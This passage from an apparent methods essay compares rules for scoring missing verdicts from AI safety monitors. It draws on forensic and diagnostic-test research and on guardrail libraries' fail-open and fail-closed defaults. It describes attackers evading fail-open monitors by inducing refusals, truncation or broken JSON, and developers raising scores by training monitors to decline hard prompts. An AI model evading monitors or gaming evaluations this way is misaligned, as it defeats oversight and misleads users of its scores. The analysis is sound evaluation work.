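| Excluded | 20 / 981 | 2.04% |
| Counted as errors | 1,881 / 2,842 | 66.19% |

Excluding missing verdicts nearly triples the rate that the usual practice gives. Handwriting researchers had a similar argument over a smaller difference. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objected that a study had in effect counted inconclusives as correct, and calculated that excluding them would raise its false-positive rate from 3.1% to 3.6%. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, answered that they did not count inconclusives as correct, because an inconclusive never adds to their true-positive or true-negative rates. Both descriptions are accurate. Including inconclusives in every denominator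 lowers both the error rate and the accuracy rate, so a reader who sees only the error rate gets too favourable an impression.

Dror and Scurich (2020) argue that "inconclusive" can be a wrong answer, depending on the marks on the items. If the marks are clear enough to support a conclusion, "inconclusive" is an error, and if they are too poor, any other answer is an error. Dror and Scurich suggest that a panel of experts, or the majority of the examiners in the study, could decide which items have clear enough marks. Applied to monitors, their rule would penalize an abstention on a plain request for a nerve-agent recipe but not on an ambiguous request.

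This rule is attractive because it distinguishes reasonable caution from avoidance, but it is difficult to find someone to apply it. Guyll and colleagues point out that a panel may be inconsistent over time, or confidently wrong about the source. The rule can also count a true answer as an error, when an examiner correctly identifies a pair that the panel considers too unclear to judge. Biedermann objects that the rule treats "inconclusive" as a third state of the world alongside "same source" and "different source". These objections seem strong enough to rule out using a panel's opinion as the sole measure of accuracy, though it could still help a laboratory find examiners who avoid decisions.

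Albright (2022), in *How to make better forensic decisions*, criticizes exclusion most directly, calling it "circular reasoning" to report low error rates that leave out inconclusives. Examiners will score well if the score covers only the comparisons they found easy. Albright uses a mathematical model of an examiner who declines to decide whenever the marks are ambiguous, and finds that the average error rate more than doubles when the ambiguous comparisons are included. An examiner can therefore lower the reported error rate just by treating more marks as ambiguous, without getting any better at the task.

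This is a good objection to treating an "exclude" rate as a measure of overall skill. But the claim that such rates are uninformative goes too far, because examiners can still be wrong about the cases they choose to answer. In *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, Scurich and Albright (2026) report results from a 2023 commercial proficiency test for three bullets that came from a different gun than the reference bullet, though one of a similar type. Examiners gave 161 wrong identifications, 272 correct eliminations and 407 inconclusive findings. The false-positive rate is 19% with the inconclusives in the denominator and 37% without them, slightly above the "as high as 35%" that Scurich and Albright give. They maintain that every answer must be scored, but in this case excluding the inconclusives gives the higher false-positive rate.

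Albright proposes abolishing the inconclusive option in tests. Examiners would have to choose between identification and elimination every time and rate their confidence on an eight-point scale. Researchers could then see how accuracy changes with confidence, much as they can for AI models by plotting risk against coverage. This would help with a monitor that hedges, but less with one that refuses. In *BELLS-O*, gpt-oss-20b often gave no verdict even though its instructions allowed only 1 or 0.

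### Inconclusives as unanswered survey questions

The statisticians Dorfman and Valliant approach the dispute from three directions, beginning with an ideal in which a machine measures how similar the marks on two bullets are. With enough test firings, researchers would know how often each degree of similarity occurs for bullets from the same gun and for bullets from different guns. The ratio of these two frequencies, the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the marks favour one explanation over the other. Dorfman and Valliant suggest that "inconclusive" might be justified when the ratio favours neither explanation by more than about eight to one. An examiner who reported it for a pair well outside this range would be making an error that could be identified without a panel.

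Such measurements aren't yet available for most guns. In one study that Dorfman and Valliant cite, an algorithm reached a conclusion on every comparison with an error rate of 1.25%, while human examiners judged 28.2% of a subset of them inconclusive. The marks evidently contained information that the examiners did not use. But the study covered only one kind of mark from one model of gun, and Dorfman and Valliant decline to generalize from it.

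Their second approach comes from survey sampling and is the most useful one for monitors. A study's comparisons are a sample that should represent real casework, and an inconclusive finding resembles a survey question left blank. Pollsters don't count blanks as wrong answers, but they do check whether the people who left the question blank differ from those who answered, because if they do, the answers no longer represent everyone. Inconclusives can likewise make an error rate unreliable without being errors themselves, so someone can accept Arkes and Koehler's account of what "inconclusive" means and still doubt an error rate that excludes such findings.

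The FBI study gives some evidence that the blanks do not depend only on the bullets. When examiners looked at the same bullets a second time, they chose the same category for 79.0% of same-gun comparisons and 64.7% of different-gun ones. If the category depended only on the marks, these figures would be close to 100%. Monitors are similarly unstable, as repeated runs of gpt-oss-20b on the same requests showed.

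The third approach treats the studies as experiments on people. The examiners know that researchers are testing them and that a wrong identification would embarrass their profession, so they may report "inconclusive" in a study when they would have reported an identification in a real case. Dorfman and Valliant recommend slipping test items into ordinary casework without telling the examiners. Companies could similarly mix labelled cases into a monitor's normal traffic, which would also show whether the deployed system loses more verdicts than the test harness did.

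Dorfman and Valliant think that researchers can give only a range for the error rate until better studies exist. For the FBI study's different-gun bullets, that range runs from 0.70% to 66.19%, which is too wide to be much use to a court. The range would be narrow for a monitor that answers nearly everything, and its evaluators could exclude the few missing verdicts without worrying much about the assumption, but they can't do so for a monitor that leaves a quarter of its cases unanswered.

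### Separating the item from the examiner

The arguments so far treat all the inconclusives in a study alike or judge them one at a time. *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (Luby and Kadane, 2025) instead looks at how they are distributed across examiners and items. It describes two hypothetical studies in which eight examiners each judge the same four items, and a quarter of all findings are inconclusive. In the first study, the inconclusives all come from two examiners, who call every item inconclusive. In the second, they all come from one difficult item, which all eight examiners call inconclusive.

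To measure this, Luby and Kadane calculate the percentage of inconclusive findings for each examiner and the variance (a measure of spread) of these percentages. They do the same for each item. The share of inconclusives that they attribute to the examiners is then

r = examiner variance / (examiner variance + item variance)

Luby and Kadane count a share r of the inconclusives as failures and add them to the ordinary errors. They call the result a "failure rate" to distinguish it from an error rate. In the study with two indecisive examiners, every item has the same 25% inconclusive rate, so the item variance is zero and r is 1. In the study with one difficult item, every examiner has the same inconclusive rate, so r is 0.

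The simple calculation can mislead when examiners judge different items, because someone who happened to receive hard items will look indecisive. Luby and Kadane therefore also fit a model from educational testing. It gives each examiner a value θ for the tendency to reach conclusions and each item a value ζ for how readily it allows one:

probability of a conclusion = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ + ζ)))

An examiner with a high θ usually reaches a conclusion even on an item with a fairly low ζ. The model estimates the θ and ζ values together, and r is then calculated from their variances.

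They applied both methods to the FBI bullet data and to an older study in which 169 examiners compared fingerprints. The bullet figures below cover examiners who made at least one elimination based on the marks of an individual gun.

| Comparisons | r, simple | r, model | Reported error rate | Failure rate, model | All inconclusives as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, same source | 6.5% | 6.7% | 7.5% | 10.6% | 54.8% |
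| Fingerprints, different source | 15.5% | 20.0% | 0.1% | 4.2% | 20.8% |
| Bullets, same source | 53% | 37% | 3.6% | 11.6% | 25.5% |
| Bullets, different source | 74% | 87% | 0.8% | 50.7% | 58.3% |

Fingerprint examiners mostly agreed on which prints were too poor to judge. For bullets from different guns, whether a comparison was called inconclusive depended much more on the examiner. Excluding inconclusives is therefore easier to defend in the fingerprint study than in the bullet study, although both had a great many.

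The simple method has a weakness when examiners share a habit. Some laboratories, including the FBI's, do not allow eliminations based on individual marks unless the examiner has the gun itself. Luby and Kadane did a separate analysis of the examiners who never made such eliminations. Nearly all of these examiners' findings on different-gun bullets were inconclusive, so their percentages hardly varied, and the simple method attributed only 25% of the inconclusives to them. The model, which compares both groups of examiners on the same scale of item difficulty, attributed 99.5%. If every examiner in the study had followed the same policy, there would have been no comparison group to reveal it.

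The value of r also depends on the choice of items. Adding some very easy and some very hard items increases the item variance and lowers r, even if the examiners behave as before. Biedermann welcomes the analysis but doubts the step from r to a failure rate. If a single inconclusive can't be an error, it is unclear how a fraction of them can count as failures in aggregate. It is probably safer to use r to describe where the inconclusives come from than to correct the score.

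### What the analysis would need for monitors

The same method, applied to monitors, would show whether missing verdicts come mainly from particular prompts or particular monitors. If most monitors fail to give a verdict on the same few prompts, those prompts may be the problem, and excluding them would affect every monitor similarly. If one monitor fails where the others answer, excluding those prompts leaves a defect of that monitor out of its score.

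The analysis would need many monitors that have all run on the same cases. The forensic studies had about 170 examiners each. Waibl and colleagues ran only 19 monitors on their jailbreak and prompt-injection tests, and most of the excluded replies came from two of them. With so few monitors, chance alone creates apparent differences between prompts. If each monitor's missing verdicts fell on prompts completely at random, r should be 1, but the simple formula would give only about 0.8 at the rates Waibl and colleagues report. A model like Luby and Kadane's can account for this effect of chance, but its estimate of how much monitors vary would still depend largely on the two monitors with the most excluded replies.

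The analysis would also need repeated runs. A monitor that gives no readable verdict on a particular prompt in any run has a stable problem with that prompt, while one that fails in two runs out of five may answer if the harness retries the prompt. A single run can't distinguish the two problems. With several runs, the analysis could include the run as a third source of variance, alongside the monitor and the case.

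Evaluators would have to publish the outcome of every run on every case, not just totals. Forensic researchers often don't do this either; only three of the seven black-box studies that Luby and Kadane list released individual responses. For monitors, each record should also give the cause of a missing verdict, because a harness that cuts off long replies from every monitor would make the affected prompts look inherently difficult. Provider blocks cause a similar problem, because monitors behind the same company's filter will fail on the same prompts, much like examiners who follow the same laboratory policy. The analysis therefore needs monitors from different providers to separate the filter's effect from the difficulty of the prompts.

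## The case for counting missing verdicts as errors

A company that runs a monitor needs a decision on every message. If the monitor refuses to classify a request for weapons instructions, the company knows no more about that request than it would without a monitor. Counting the refusal as an error makes the score reflect this failure, which leaving the case out would hide.

The rule also lets evaluators compare all monitors on the same cases. *BELLS-O* excludes missing verdicts, so its jailbreak and prompt-injection rates for gpt-oss-20b are based on about 16,000 of the 21,277 prompts, while the rates for most other monitors are based on nearly all of them. Guyll and colleagues give comparability as one reason to include inconclusive findings when evaluating forensic techniques.

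Finally, counting missing verdicts as errors prevents a monitor from improving its score by staying silent. Suppose a monitor is right about 90% of the prompts it answers but has only a 60% chance of being right about the next one. If evaluators exclude missing verdicts, answering will on average lower its accuracy, so it does better by staying silent. If they count missing verdicts as errors, it does better by answering, because silence is always marked wrong. This matters mainly for developers, who could otherwise raise a monitor's score by training it to decline difficult prompts.

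### Wrong whatever the truth, or treated as a pass

The worst-case rule is the "error" rule from earlier, which counts a missing verdict as wrong whatever the correct answer is. The "pass" rule differs only on benign cases, where it doesn't count a missing verdict as an error.

The argument about silence only works for the worst-case rule. A monitor that never returns anything has a detection rate of 0% under either rule, but its false-positive rate is 100% under the worst-case rule and 0% under the "pass" rule, which counts silence as a pass. The invented monitor from earlier has an overall accuracy of 80% under the worst-case rule and 84% under the "pass" rule. The extra four points come from 80 benign prompts that it never classified. If a monitor often flags harmless chemistry questions, its developer could lower its false-positive rate under the "pass" rule by making it decline them.

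The worst-case rule makes sense as a way to count correct verdicts, although no deployed system can follow it in the way that a system that fails open follows the "pass" rule. The invented monitor correctly flagged 700 of the 1,000 harmful cases and correctly cleared 900 of the 1,000 benign ones. Both counts are true however the missing verdicts are treated. Publishing a "false-positive rate of 10%" is more misleading, because a buyer would expect 100 false alarms per 1,000 benign prompts when the monitor raised only 20. Evaluators who use the worst-case rule should probably report the share of benign cases cleared instead.

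### Heart scans that nobody can read

Medical researchers call the worst-case rule "intention to diagnose". The name adapts "intention to treat", the practice in drug trials of analysing patients in their assigned group even if they stopped taking the drug. Similarly, a patient whose test fails stays in the count because a doctor meant to use the test to diagnose them.

Much of the evidence about this rule comes from coronary CT angiography, an X-ray scan that shows whether the heart's arteries have narrowed. Researchers check its results against conventional angiography, a more invasive test. Some CT scans are unreadable, especially where calcium has built up in the arteries. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) recommends intention to diagnose for unreadable scans and warns that excluding ambiguous ones could leave only the clearest cases of disease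 and health, which would make the test look more accurate than it is.

Schütz's medical dissertation, *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise* (2013), measured how much the rule matters. It was based on a 2012 paper with Schlattmann and Dewey. The search found 120 prospective studies, with 10,287 patients, in which every patient had both procedures. The studies handled unreadable scans in very different ways, and only 26, with 2,298 patients, gave enough detail to calculate the results both with and without those scans.

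Pooled across the 26 studies, sensitivity (the medical term for the detection rate) was 98.2% with unreadable scans excluded and 92.7% under intention to diagnose. The positive likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common a positive scan is among patients with the disease as among those without it, fell from 9.1 to 4.4, so a positive scan became about half as informative. Schütz concludes that intention to diagnose gives a more realistic picture of what the test can do in practice.

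Ma, Suri and Chu (2014) reanalysed the same 26 studies in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, handling the unreadable scans in five different ways. Their results include specificity, which is the share of patients without the disease whom the test clears, or 100% minus the false-positive rate.

| Treatment of unreadable scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
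|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 98.0% | 87.4% |
| Counted as errors (intention to diagnose) | 91.7% | 76.2% |
| Counted as positive | 98.1% | 75.9% |
| Counted as negative | 91.7% | 89.0% |
| Treated as missing data in a trivariate model | 98.0% | 87.5% |

Counting unreadable scans as errors (intention to diagnose) instead of excluding them raises the share of diseased patients missed from 2.0% to 8.3%, a large change for a scan that doctors use to rule out disease. The false-positive rate nearly doubles, from 12.6% to 23.8%.

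### Whether the worst-case rule is too harsh

Ma and colleagues think that intention to diagnose underestimates the test. Their trivariate model estimates sensitivity, specificity and prevalence (the share of patients who have the disease) together. It uses the patients with unreadable scans to estimate prevalence, but assumes that their scans would have been right as often as everyone else's if someone could have read them. For patients with the disease, this means

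Pr(positive | diseased, readable) = Pr(positive | diseased)

The left side is the sensitivity with unreadable scans excluded. If the equation holds, excluding them gives the right sensitivity, and intention to diagnose gives one that is too low. The equation can hold even if unreadable scans are more common among healthy patients than among sick ones.

To see how large the bias could be, Ma and colleagues simulated 5,000 meta-analyses of 30 studies each, with a true sensitivity of 70% and a true specificity of 90%. When 10% of results in both groups were unreadable, excluding them gave estimates within 0.3% of the true values. Intention to diagnose underestimated sensitivity by 12.6% of its true value and specificity by 11.9%. But every simulation assumed that the unreadable results would have been as accurate as the rest, so the simulations didn't test whether that is true of real scans.

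Nikoloulopoulos (2020), in *A multinomial quadrivariate D-vine copula mixed model for meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, objects that the observed data cannot verify this assumption. The paper's model treats "unreadable" as a third result alongside positive and negative. The best-fitting version gave a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 77% across 30 studies of coronary CT angiography. Intention to diagnose gave the same figures, while exclusion gave 97% and 85%.

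This agreement is weaker support for intention to diagnose than it looks. Both the model and intention to diagnose define sensitivity as the share of all diseased patients, including those with unreadable scans, who get a positive scan, so their results should nearly agree. The model estimates that 6% of scans were unreadable among diseased patients and 11% among the others. Multiplying the "exclude" figures by the readable shares gives about 91% and 76%, so the unreadable scans account for almost the whole difference. Nikoloulopoulos adds that comparing how well the different types of model fit the data is inconclusive.

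The disagreement is therefore mostly about what sensitivity should mean. Ma and colleagues want to know how accurate the test would be if every scan were readable, while Schütz wants to know how often a patient who goes for a scan gets a correct result. A hospital deciding whether to use the scan needs Schütz's figure, and a company choosing a monitor needs the same kind of figure. Schütz's figure also requires no assumption about what the missing results would have been, which seems a strong argument for the worst-case rule.

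It is still best to label the result clearly. *Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography*, a 2019 meta-analysis of individual patient data, uses intention to diagnose and calls it a "worst case scenario". Readers then know that the test might do better if more scans were readable.

### Valid and invalid inconclusive results

The rule need not apply to every kind of missing verdict. *Diagnostic accuracy studies* (Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues, 2013) divides inconclusive medical results into valid and invalid ones. A result is valid but inconclusive if the test worked properly but gave no clearly positive or negative answer, such as a blood value where the healthy and diseased ranges overlap. Repeating the test should give much the same result. An invalid result is missing or uninterpretable, perhaps because skin bacteria contaminated a urine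 sample or something in the patient's body blocked the view.

They illustrate the difference with a study of CT scans for bladder cancer. Five of 747 results were uninterpretable because of technical failures unrelated to the disease. The researchers excluded these and reported the causes, which Shinkins and colleagues consider acceptable. Another 111 results, or 15%, were valid but inconclusive. The scan was right 99% of the time when these inconclusive results were left out, but only 84% of the time when they were included in the total. The 84% figure, known as the test's "effectiveness", is overall accuracy under the worst-case rule.

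Shinkins and colleagues do not consider this figure a complete solution, because readers may ignore an unfamiliar statistic and look only at sensitivity and specificity. They argue that no single method is best and that the analysis should follow how doctors will use the test. They also found that many studies don't give readers enough information to choose a method themselves. Of 1,156 diagnostic studies in 22 reviews, only 35% adequately reported whether they had inconclusive results.

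A monitor's hedged verdict or permitted abstention resembles a valid inconclusive result, because the monitor did the task and gave an intermediate answer. A timeout is clearly invalid. Written refusals are harder to classify because they contain no verdict, yet the evaluation procedure may have worked perfectly. The content of the prompt may have caused the refusal, much as calcium in an artery can make a scan unreadable.

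How to score a missing verdict depends more on its cause than on its category. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) describes three patterns for uninterpretable results. They can occur at random, depend only on whether the patient has the disease, or also depend on what the test would have shown. Excluding them distorts sensitivity and specificity only in the third pattern, but researchers can't tell from the data alone which pattern they have. A dropped connection to a monitor is probably random, so evaluators can safely repeat or exclude the case. They can't assume this about a refusal, because whatever in the prompt made the model refuse may also affect how easily it would have recognized the harm.

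### Choosing the question before the study

Schütz and Ma's group reached different figures from the same scans because they were answering different questions. Fierenz, Akacha and colleagues (2025), in *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, propose that investigators decide which question a study will answer before it begins. An estimand is the exact quantity a study aims to estimate. The idea comes from drug trials, where an international guideline introduced it in 2019.

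For a diagnostic test, investigators specify the population, the condition they want to detect, the test and its decision rule, and the measure of accuracy. They also list the "interfering events" that could affect or prevent a result, and choose one of the framework's six strategies for each. These strategies apply fairly well to monitors.

| Strategy | Treatment of an affected case | Nearest equivalent for a monitor |
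|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic policy | Use the result despite the event | Accept a readable verdict in a badly formatted reply |
| Indicative event | Let the event itself count as positive, or as negative | Count a missing verdict as an alarm, or as a pass |
| Setback | Count the result as wrong | The worst-case rule |
| Hypothetical | Predict the result if the event could not happen | Estimate the verdict under a longer token cap |
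| While under monitoring | Use only what came before the event | Judge a truncated reply by the text before the cut |
| Principal stratum | Study only the patients who would not have the event, or only those who would | Report results for the prompts that a monitor can answer |

Fierenz and colleagues show the effect with 200 hypothetical patients, 40 of whom have lung cancer. During their CT scans, 64 of the patients cough, which blurs the images. If radiologists use the blurred scans, sensitivity is 70% and specificity is 90%. If no one coughed, the figures would be 75% and about 92%. The setback strategy lowers them to 30% and 69%.

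The setback figures are so low partly because many of the blurred scans gave correct results, which the strategy counts as errors. Radiologists found the cancer in 16 of the 24 patients who had it and coughed, but the strategy counts all 24 as misses. The worst-case rule for missing verdicts is milder, because there are no correct answers for it to overturn.

Fierenz and colleagues suggest the setback strategy for scans interrupted by technical failures, while Shinkins and colleagues accept excluding such scans. A hospital measuring the reliability of its scanning service should count the failures, but a researcher studying how well CT images reveal cancer can leave them out.

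A plan for testing monitors could require testers to count written refusals as errors, retry dropped connections and rerun truncated replies with a higher length limit. Publishing the plan in advance would stop developers from choosing whichever rule gives their monitor the best score. It would also help readers compare evaluations over time. Waibl and colleagues counted written refusals as misses in an earlier run and later excluded them, so a monitor's detection rate could have risen between the runs even if its replies hadn't changed.

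### When the penalty is unfair

Critics of the worst-case rule can fairly object that it scores a cautious monitor that withholds a verdict the same as one that gives a wrong verdict. Suppose two monitors each flag 900 of 1,000 harmful requests. The first passes the other 100 as safe, and the second gives no verdict on them. Under the rule, both have a detection rate of 90%. But if people review every case without a verdict, they can still catch the second monitor's 100 failures, while the first monitor's failures look like ordinary passes. The rule also encourages guessing, because a random guess scores better on average than no verdict.

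This objection is strongest when the instructions allow the monitor to abstain and someone will review the case. A lighter penalty would then make more sense. The objection is much weaker when a monitor refuses a task that offers only two answers. The refusals from gpt-oss-20b in *BELLS-O* were reactions to the user's request, and there is little reason to think they expressed careful doubt about whether the request was harmful. If nobody reviews the unanswered cases, even a sensible abstention leaves the company without the decision it needed.

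A second problem is that the rule combines formatting skill and judgement in one score. A monitor that recognizes harm well but often outputs invalid JSON can get the same detection rate as one that formats every answer correctly but recognizes less harm.

Counting missing verdicts as errors can penalize a monitor that judged a case correctly but gave an answer the parser couldn't read. This hardly matters to a company that will use the same prompt and parser as the evaluators, since a correct judgement that its software can't read won't stop anything. It matters more to researchers who want to know whether models can recognize harm at all. Publishing coverage on harmful cases (the share that received a readable verdict) solves most of the problem, because readers can then calculate the detection rate with missing verdicts excluded.

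The rule is hardest to defend when the harness caused the fault. Old equipment caused a similar problem in a comparison of heart tests. *The effectiveness of coronary computed tomography angiography and functional testing* (2024) combined data from many studies, and nearly half of the patients in its CT data came from 14 studies that used older scanners. Those studies produced most of the unreadable scans, which lowered the CT results under the worst-case rule. CT still did better than the two tests it was compared with, but its figures probably understate how well modern scanners perform.

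Harness faults can have a larger effect. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, one judge's share of readable calls rose from about 76% to at least 99.8% with structured output. If the judge was right on 90% of readable calls both before and after the change, its accuracy under the worst-case rule would have risen from about 68% to about 90%, even though its judgement had not improved.

Evaluators can often find out whether a token cap caused the missing verdicts by rerunning the truncated cases with a higher cap. This check would be useful for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *BELLS-O*, even though Waibl and colleagues have a good reason to attribute the truncated replies to the model. If a higher cap produced the verdicts and a company could accept the extra time and cost, counting the truncated replies as errors would understate how useful the monitor could be. If the company has to keep the lower cap because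 users are waiting for a reply, the truncated replies should count as errors whatever the rerun shows.

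## The case for counting missing verdicts as alarms

When a monitor returns no verdict, a fail-closed system holds the message back as if the monitor had flagged it. An evaluation meant to predict the system's behavior should therefore count a missing verdict as an alarm.

In a fail-open system, a missing verdict counts as a pass. The hypothetical monitor from earlier would detect 90% of harmful cases in a fail-closed system but only 70% in a fail-open one. A buyer can use a published detection rate only if the evaluators assumed the same fail mode the buyer will use.

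The fail mode matters most when someone is trying to get past the monitor. In a fail-open system, an attacker can get a request through without a "harmless" verdict by making the monitor refuse, exceed its token cap or write broken JSON. None of these tricks gets a request through a fail-closed system, although an attacker could still use them to flood the company with alarms.

*PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a fail-closed monitor that looks for confidential data in prompts to AI coding agents. It blocks a prompt if the classifier takes longer than ten seconds, the network fails, or the classifier's reply contains no decision the monitor recognizes. The developers reason that a leak is irreversible, while a false alarm "merely inconveniences the developer". This argument is convincing for leaked passwords, but less so for a service where blocking a message could do harm, such as a crisis line.

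Another argument for the rule applies however the monitor is deployed. A model often refuses to read something because the content is harmful, so a refusal is evidence of harm. If that is right, counting the refusal as a pass wrongly treats this evidence as a sign that the content is safe.

### What guardrail software does without a label

Developers of guardrail software have chosen different defaults, sometimes within one product. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library gives programmers a common interface to many guardrail models and returns a field named "valid". For *WildGuard*, *Nemotron Content Safety* and *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the library sets this field to false if it can't find a required verdict, and it records the parsing failure separately. For *Llama Guard*, the field is false only if the reply contains the word "unsafe". A garbled reply therefore blocks a message with the first three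 models but lets it through with *Llama Guard*, so a programmer who swaps models can change the fail mode without changing any setting.

The library's test results appear to use this field too. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, the false-positive rate is 79% for WildGuard and 13% for Llama Guard. Unreadable replies would raise WildGuard's rate and lower Llama Guard's. Mozilla.ai doesn't publish a count of them, but they probably explain little of the gap, because WildGuard returned a verdict on every content-moderation prompt that Waibl and colleagues gave it.

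NeMo Guardrails, a widely used toolkit, has more than one parser. According to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.llm.output_parsers*, one function reads the harm labels of a reasoning model and returns "harmful" if parsing fails. A more general function searches for keywords, treating "safe" or "no" as safe and "unsafe" or "yes" as unsafe. If a monitor replied "No, I can't help with that", this function would clear the message the monitor had refused to classify. NVIDIA tells developers to adapt the function if they write their own prompts, but doesn't specify what it returns when none of the keywords appears.

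By default, OpenAI's Guardrails library lets a request continue if a guardrail fails to run, for example because of an invalid model name. OpenAI calls this mode "Fail-Safe", although it is fail-open, and offers a stricter "Fail-Secure" mode that raises an error. With the default, a typo in the configuration could disable a monitor while the software reports that nothing triggered it. In Pydantic's AI framework, a guard that raises an exception causes a hard failure, which is neither a pass nor a flag, so the application's own code has to decide what to do.

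*No Decision Without a Record* (2026) presents a product that allows or denies the actions of AI agents. Its makers recommend that any role enforcing a policy fail closed, but the product fails open by default, letting the action run and logging an alert. The paper limits its claims about enforcing roles to those that a customer has set to fail closed. Evaluators who count missing verdicts as alarms should attach the same condition to their detection rates, because a buyer who keeps a fail-open default will get a lower rate.

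### Which missing verdicts are evidence of harm

To test whether missing verdicts are a reaction to harm, evaluators need to know how many fell on benign prompts. Waibl and colleagues publish this for their jailbreak and prompt-injection tests, where only 86 of the 4,827 written refusals from gpt-oss-20b were on benign prompts. However, 17,566 of the 21,277 prompts (83%) were harmful, so even failures unrelated to harm would mostly have fallen on harmful prompts. It is fairer to compare the share of harmful prompts refused with the share of benign prompts refused.

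| Monitor and outcome | Harmful prompts (17,566) | Benign prompts (3,711) | Harmful rate / benign rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, written refusal | 4,741 (27.0%) | 86 (2.3%) | 11.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, written refusal | 287 (1.6%) | 13 (0.4%) | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, truncated | 886 (5.0%) | 1,005 (27.1%) | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, truncated | 210 (1.2%) | 84 (2.3%) | 0.5 |
| GPT-5-nano, truncated | 328 (1.9%) | 44 (1.2%) | 1.6 |
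| Claude Haiku 4.5, truncated | 214 (1.2%) | 7 (0.2%) | 6.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b, unparseable | 308 (1.8%) | 151 (4.1%) | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, provider block | 3,821 (21.8%) | 278 (7.5%) | 2.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, provider block | 554 (3.2%) | 1 (0.03%) | 117 |

gpt-oss-20b refused 11.6 times as often on harmful prompts as on benign ones. Multiplying its published rates by the number of prompts it answered gives about 9,000 harmful prompts explicitly flagged (51%) and 170 benign ones (4.6%), so the flag rate was about 11 times as high on harmful prompts. When this model refused, the prompt was therefore about as likely to be harmful as when it answered "harmful".

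The mix of datasets doesn't explain this result. Five of the six datasets contain both harmful and benign prompts, and in each one gpt-oss-20b failed to give a verdict more often on the harmful prompts. The contrast was weakest on the public dataset WildJailbreak, where it gave no verdict on 43% of the harmful prompts and 24% of the benign ones. Some benign prompts in these tests imitate attacks, so the model may have reacted partly to jailbreak wording rather than to a harmful aim. Other models refused much less often, but 388 of their 401 refusals were also on harmful prompts.

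Truncated replies have no common pattern across models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies were truncated over five times as often on benign prompts as on harmful ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5's were truncated over six times as often on harmful prompts. Much of the Sonnet result comes from one dataset, Prompt Injection Malignant, in which the model gave no verdict on 805 of 1,367 benign prompts. On the other datasets combined, it gave none on 9.1% of benign prompts and 6.6% of harmful ones. Perhaps Sonnet began to carry out ordinary requests instead of classifying them and hit the small token cap. Either way, its truncated replies are not a sign that it had detected harm.

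The unparseable replies from gpt-oss-20b also tended to occur on benign prompts. All 26 provider errors in the tests occurred when Grok 4.1 Fast was processing benign prompts from Prompt Injection Malignant. The interface may have been failing while the harness was running that part of the data. Technical errors can therefore cluster on one kind of prompt for reasons unrelated to its content.

A provider's block is some evidence that a prompt is harmful, but some filters also block harmless text. Google's and xAI's filters stopped 950 prompts in these tests, and only two were benign. In the content-moderation tests, about 42 of the 56 requests that Google's filter blocked in an average run concerned harm to minors. Anthropic's filter was less selective. Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored together with this filter, flagged 81 of 100 benign prompts that the researchers had encoded, for example in Base64,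 while GPT-5.2 flagged none. Blocks probably account for most of those flags, since excluding blocks would remove most of the model's false positives on jailbreaks. Blocking text that is hard to read may be a sensible precaution, but such a block shows that the text was disguised, not that it was harmful.

Written refusals are therefore the best candidates for counting as alarms based on what they indicate about the prompt, though 92% of the evidence comes from one model. Provider blocks are also good candidates when the filter rarely stops benign content. The other kinds should count as alarms only if the deployed system will hold those cases back. With gpt-oss-20b, a fail-closed system would have stopped 5,063 harmful prompts that a fail-open one would have delivered, but it would also have stopped 237 benign ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, where blocks already counted as flags, failing closed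 would have stopped 1,175 harmful prompts and 1,019 benign ones.

### A perfect detection rate for silence

Under the "alarm" rule, a monitor that refuses every request detects 100% of the harmful ones but also has a false-positive rate of 100%. Evaluators can see the problem if they report both rates and the test has enough benign cases, but some tests have few or none. One of the jailbreak datasets that Waibl and colleagues use contains 1,364 harmful prompts and no benign ones, so a monitor that never answered would get a perfect score on it. In the humour benchmark, where Sharshar and colleagues count blocked replies as harmful, 1,037 of the 1,202 videos are harmful, so a model that never replied would have an accuracy of 86%.

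A monitor that answered "harmful" every time would score equally well, so the main problem is relying on a number that rewards flagging. Lakera Guard gave a verdict on every jailbreak prompt and had the highest detection rate, 95.3%, but it also flagged 81.9% of the benign prompts. The "alarm" rule at least gives developers no reason to prefer a missing verdict to a flag, because both get the same score.

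Counting missing verdicts as alarms can hide a breakdown. If a provider retires a model and every call starts to fail, the measured detection rate rises to 100%. A team that tracks only this rate would think the monitor had improved. Recording parsing failures and technical errors separately from ordinary flags prevents this mistake.

Test sets also make a refusal look like stronger evidence of harm than it would be in use. About 98% of gpt-oss-20b's refusals were on harmful prompts. If only one message in a thousand were harmful and the model refused at the same rates as in the test, about 1.2% of its refusals would be on harmful messages. Ordinary messages would probably trigger fewer refusals than benign prompts that look like attacks. But even if the refusal rate on benign messages were ten times lower, about nine in ten refusals would be on benign messages.

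### Twenty thousand extra reviews

Alarms also take up people's time. Suppose a company's monitor reads a million messages a day, of which one in a thousand is harmful. Suppose it also gives no verdict on 2% of all messages, which is close to the average rate in the jailbreak and prompt-injection tests. Sending all of those to a person would add 20,000 reviews a day. At one minute each, the reviews would take 333 hours, or about 42 people working eight hours each.

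Ordinary flags may need fewer reviews than missing verdicts do. If the monitor flags 90% of the harmful messages it classifies and 1% of the benign ones, it raises about 10,700 flags a day. Counting missing verdicts as alarms would then nearly triple the number of messages people have to read.

How many harmful messages the extra reviews can uncover depends on why the verdicts are missing. If they are missing at random, only 20 of the 20,000 messages are harmful. If they are 11.6 times as common on harmful messages, as gpt-oss-20b's refusals were, about 230 of the 20,000 are harmful. A company could therefore send refusals straight to reviewers but retry truncated replies with a higher token cap first.

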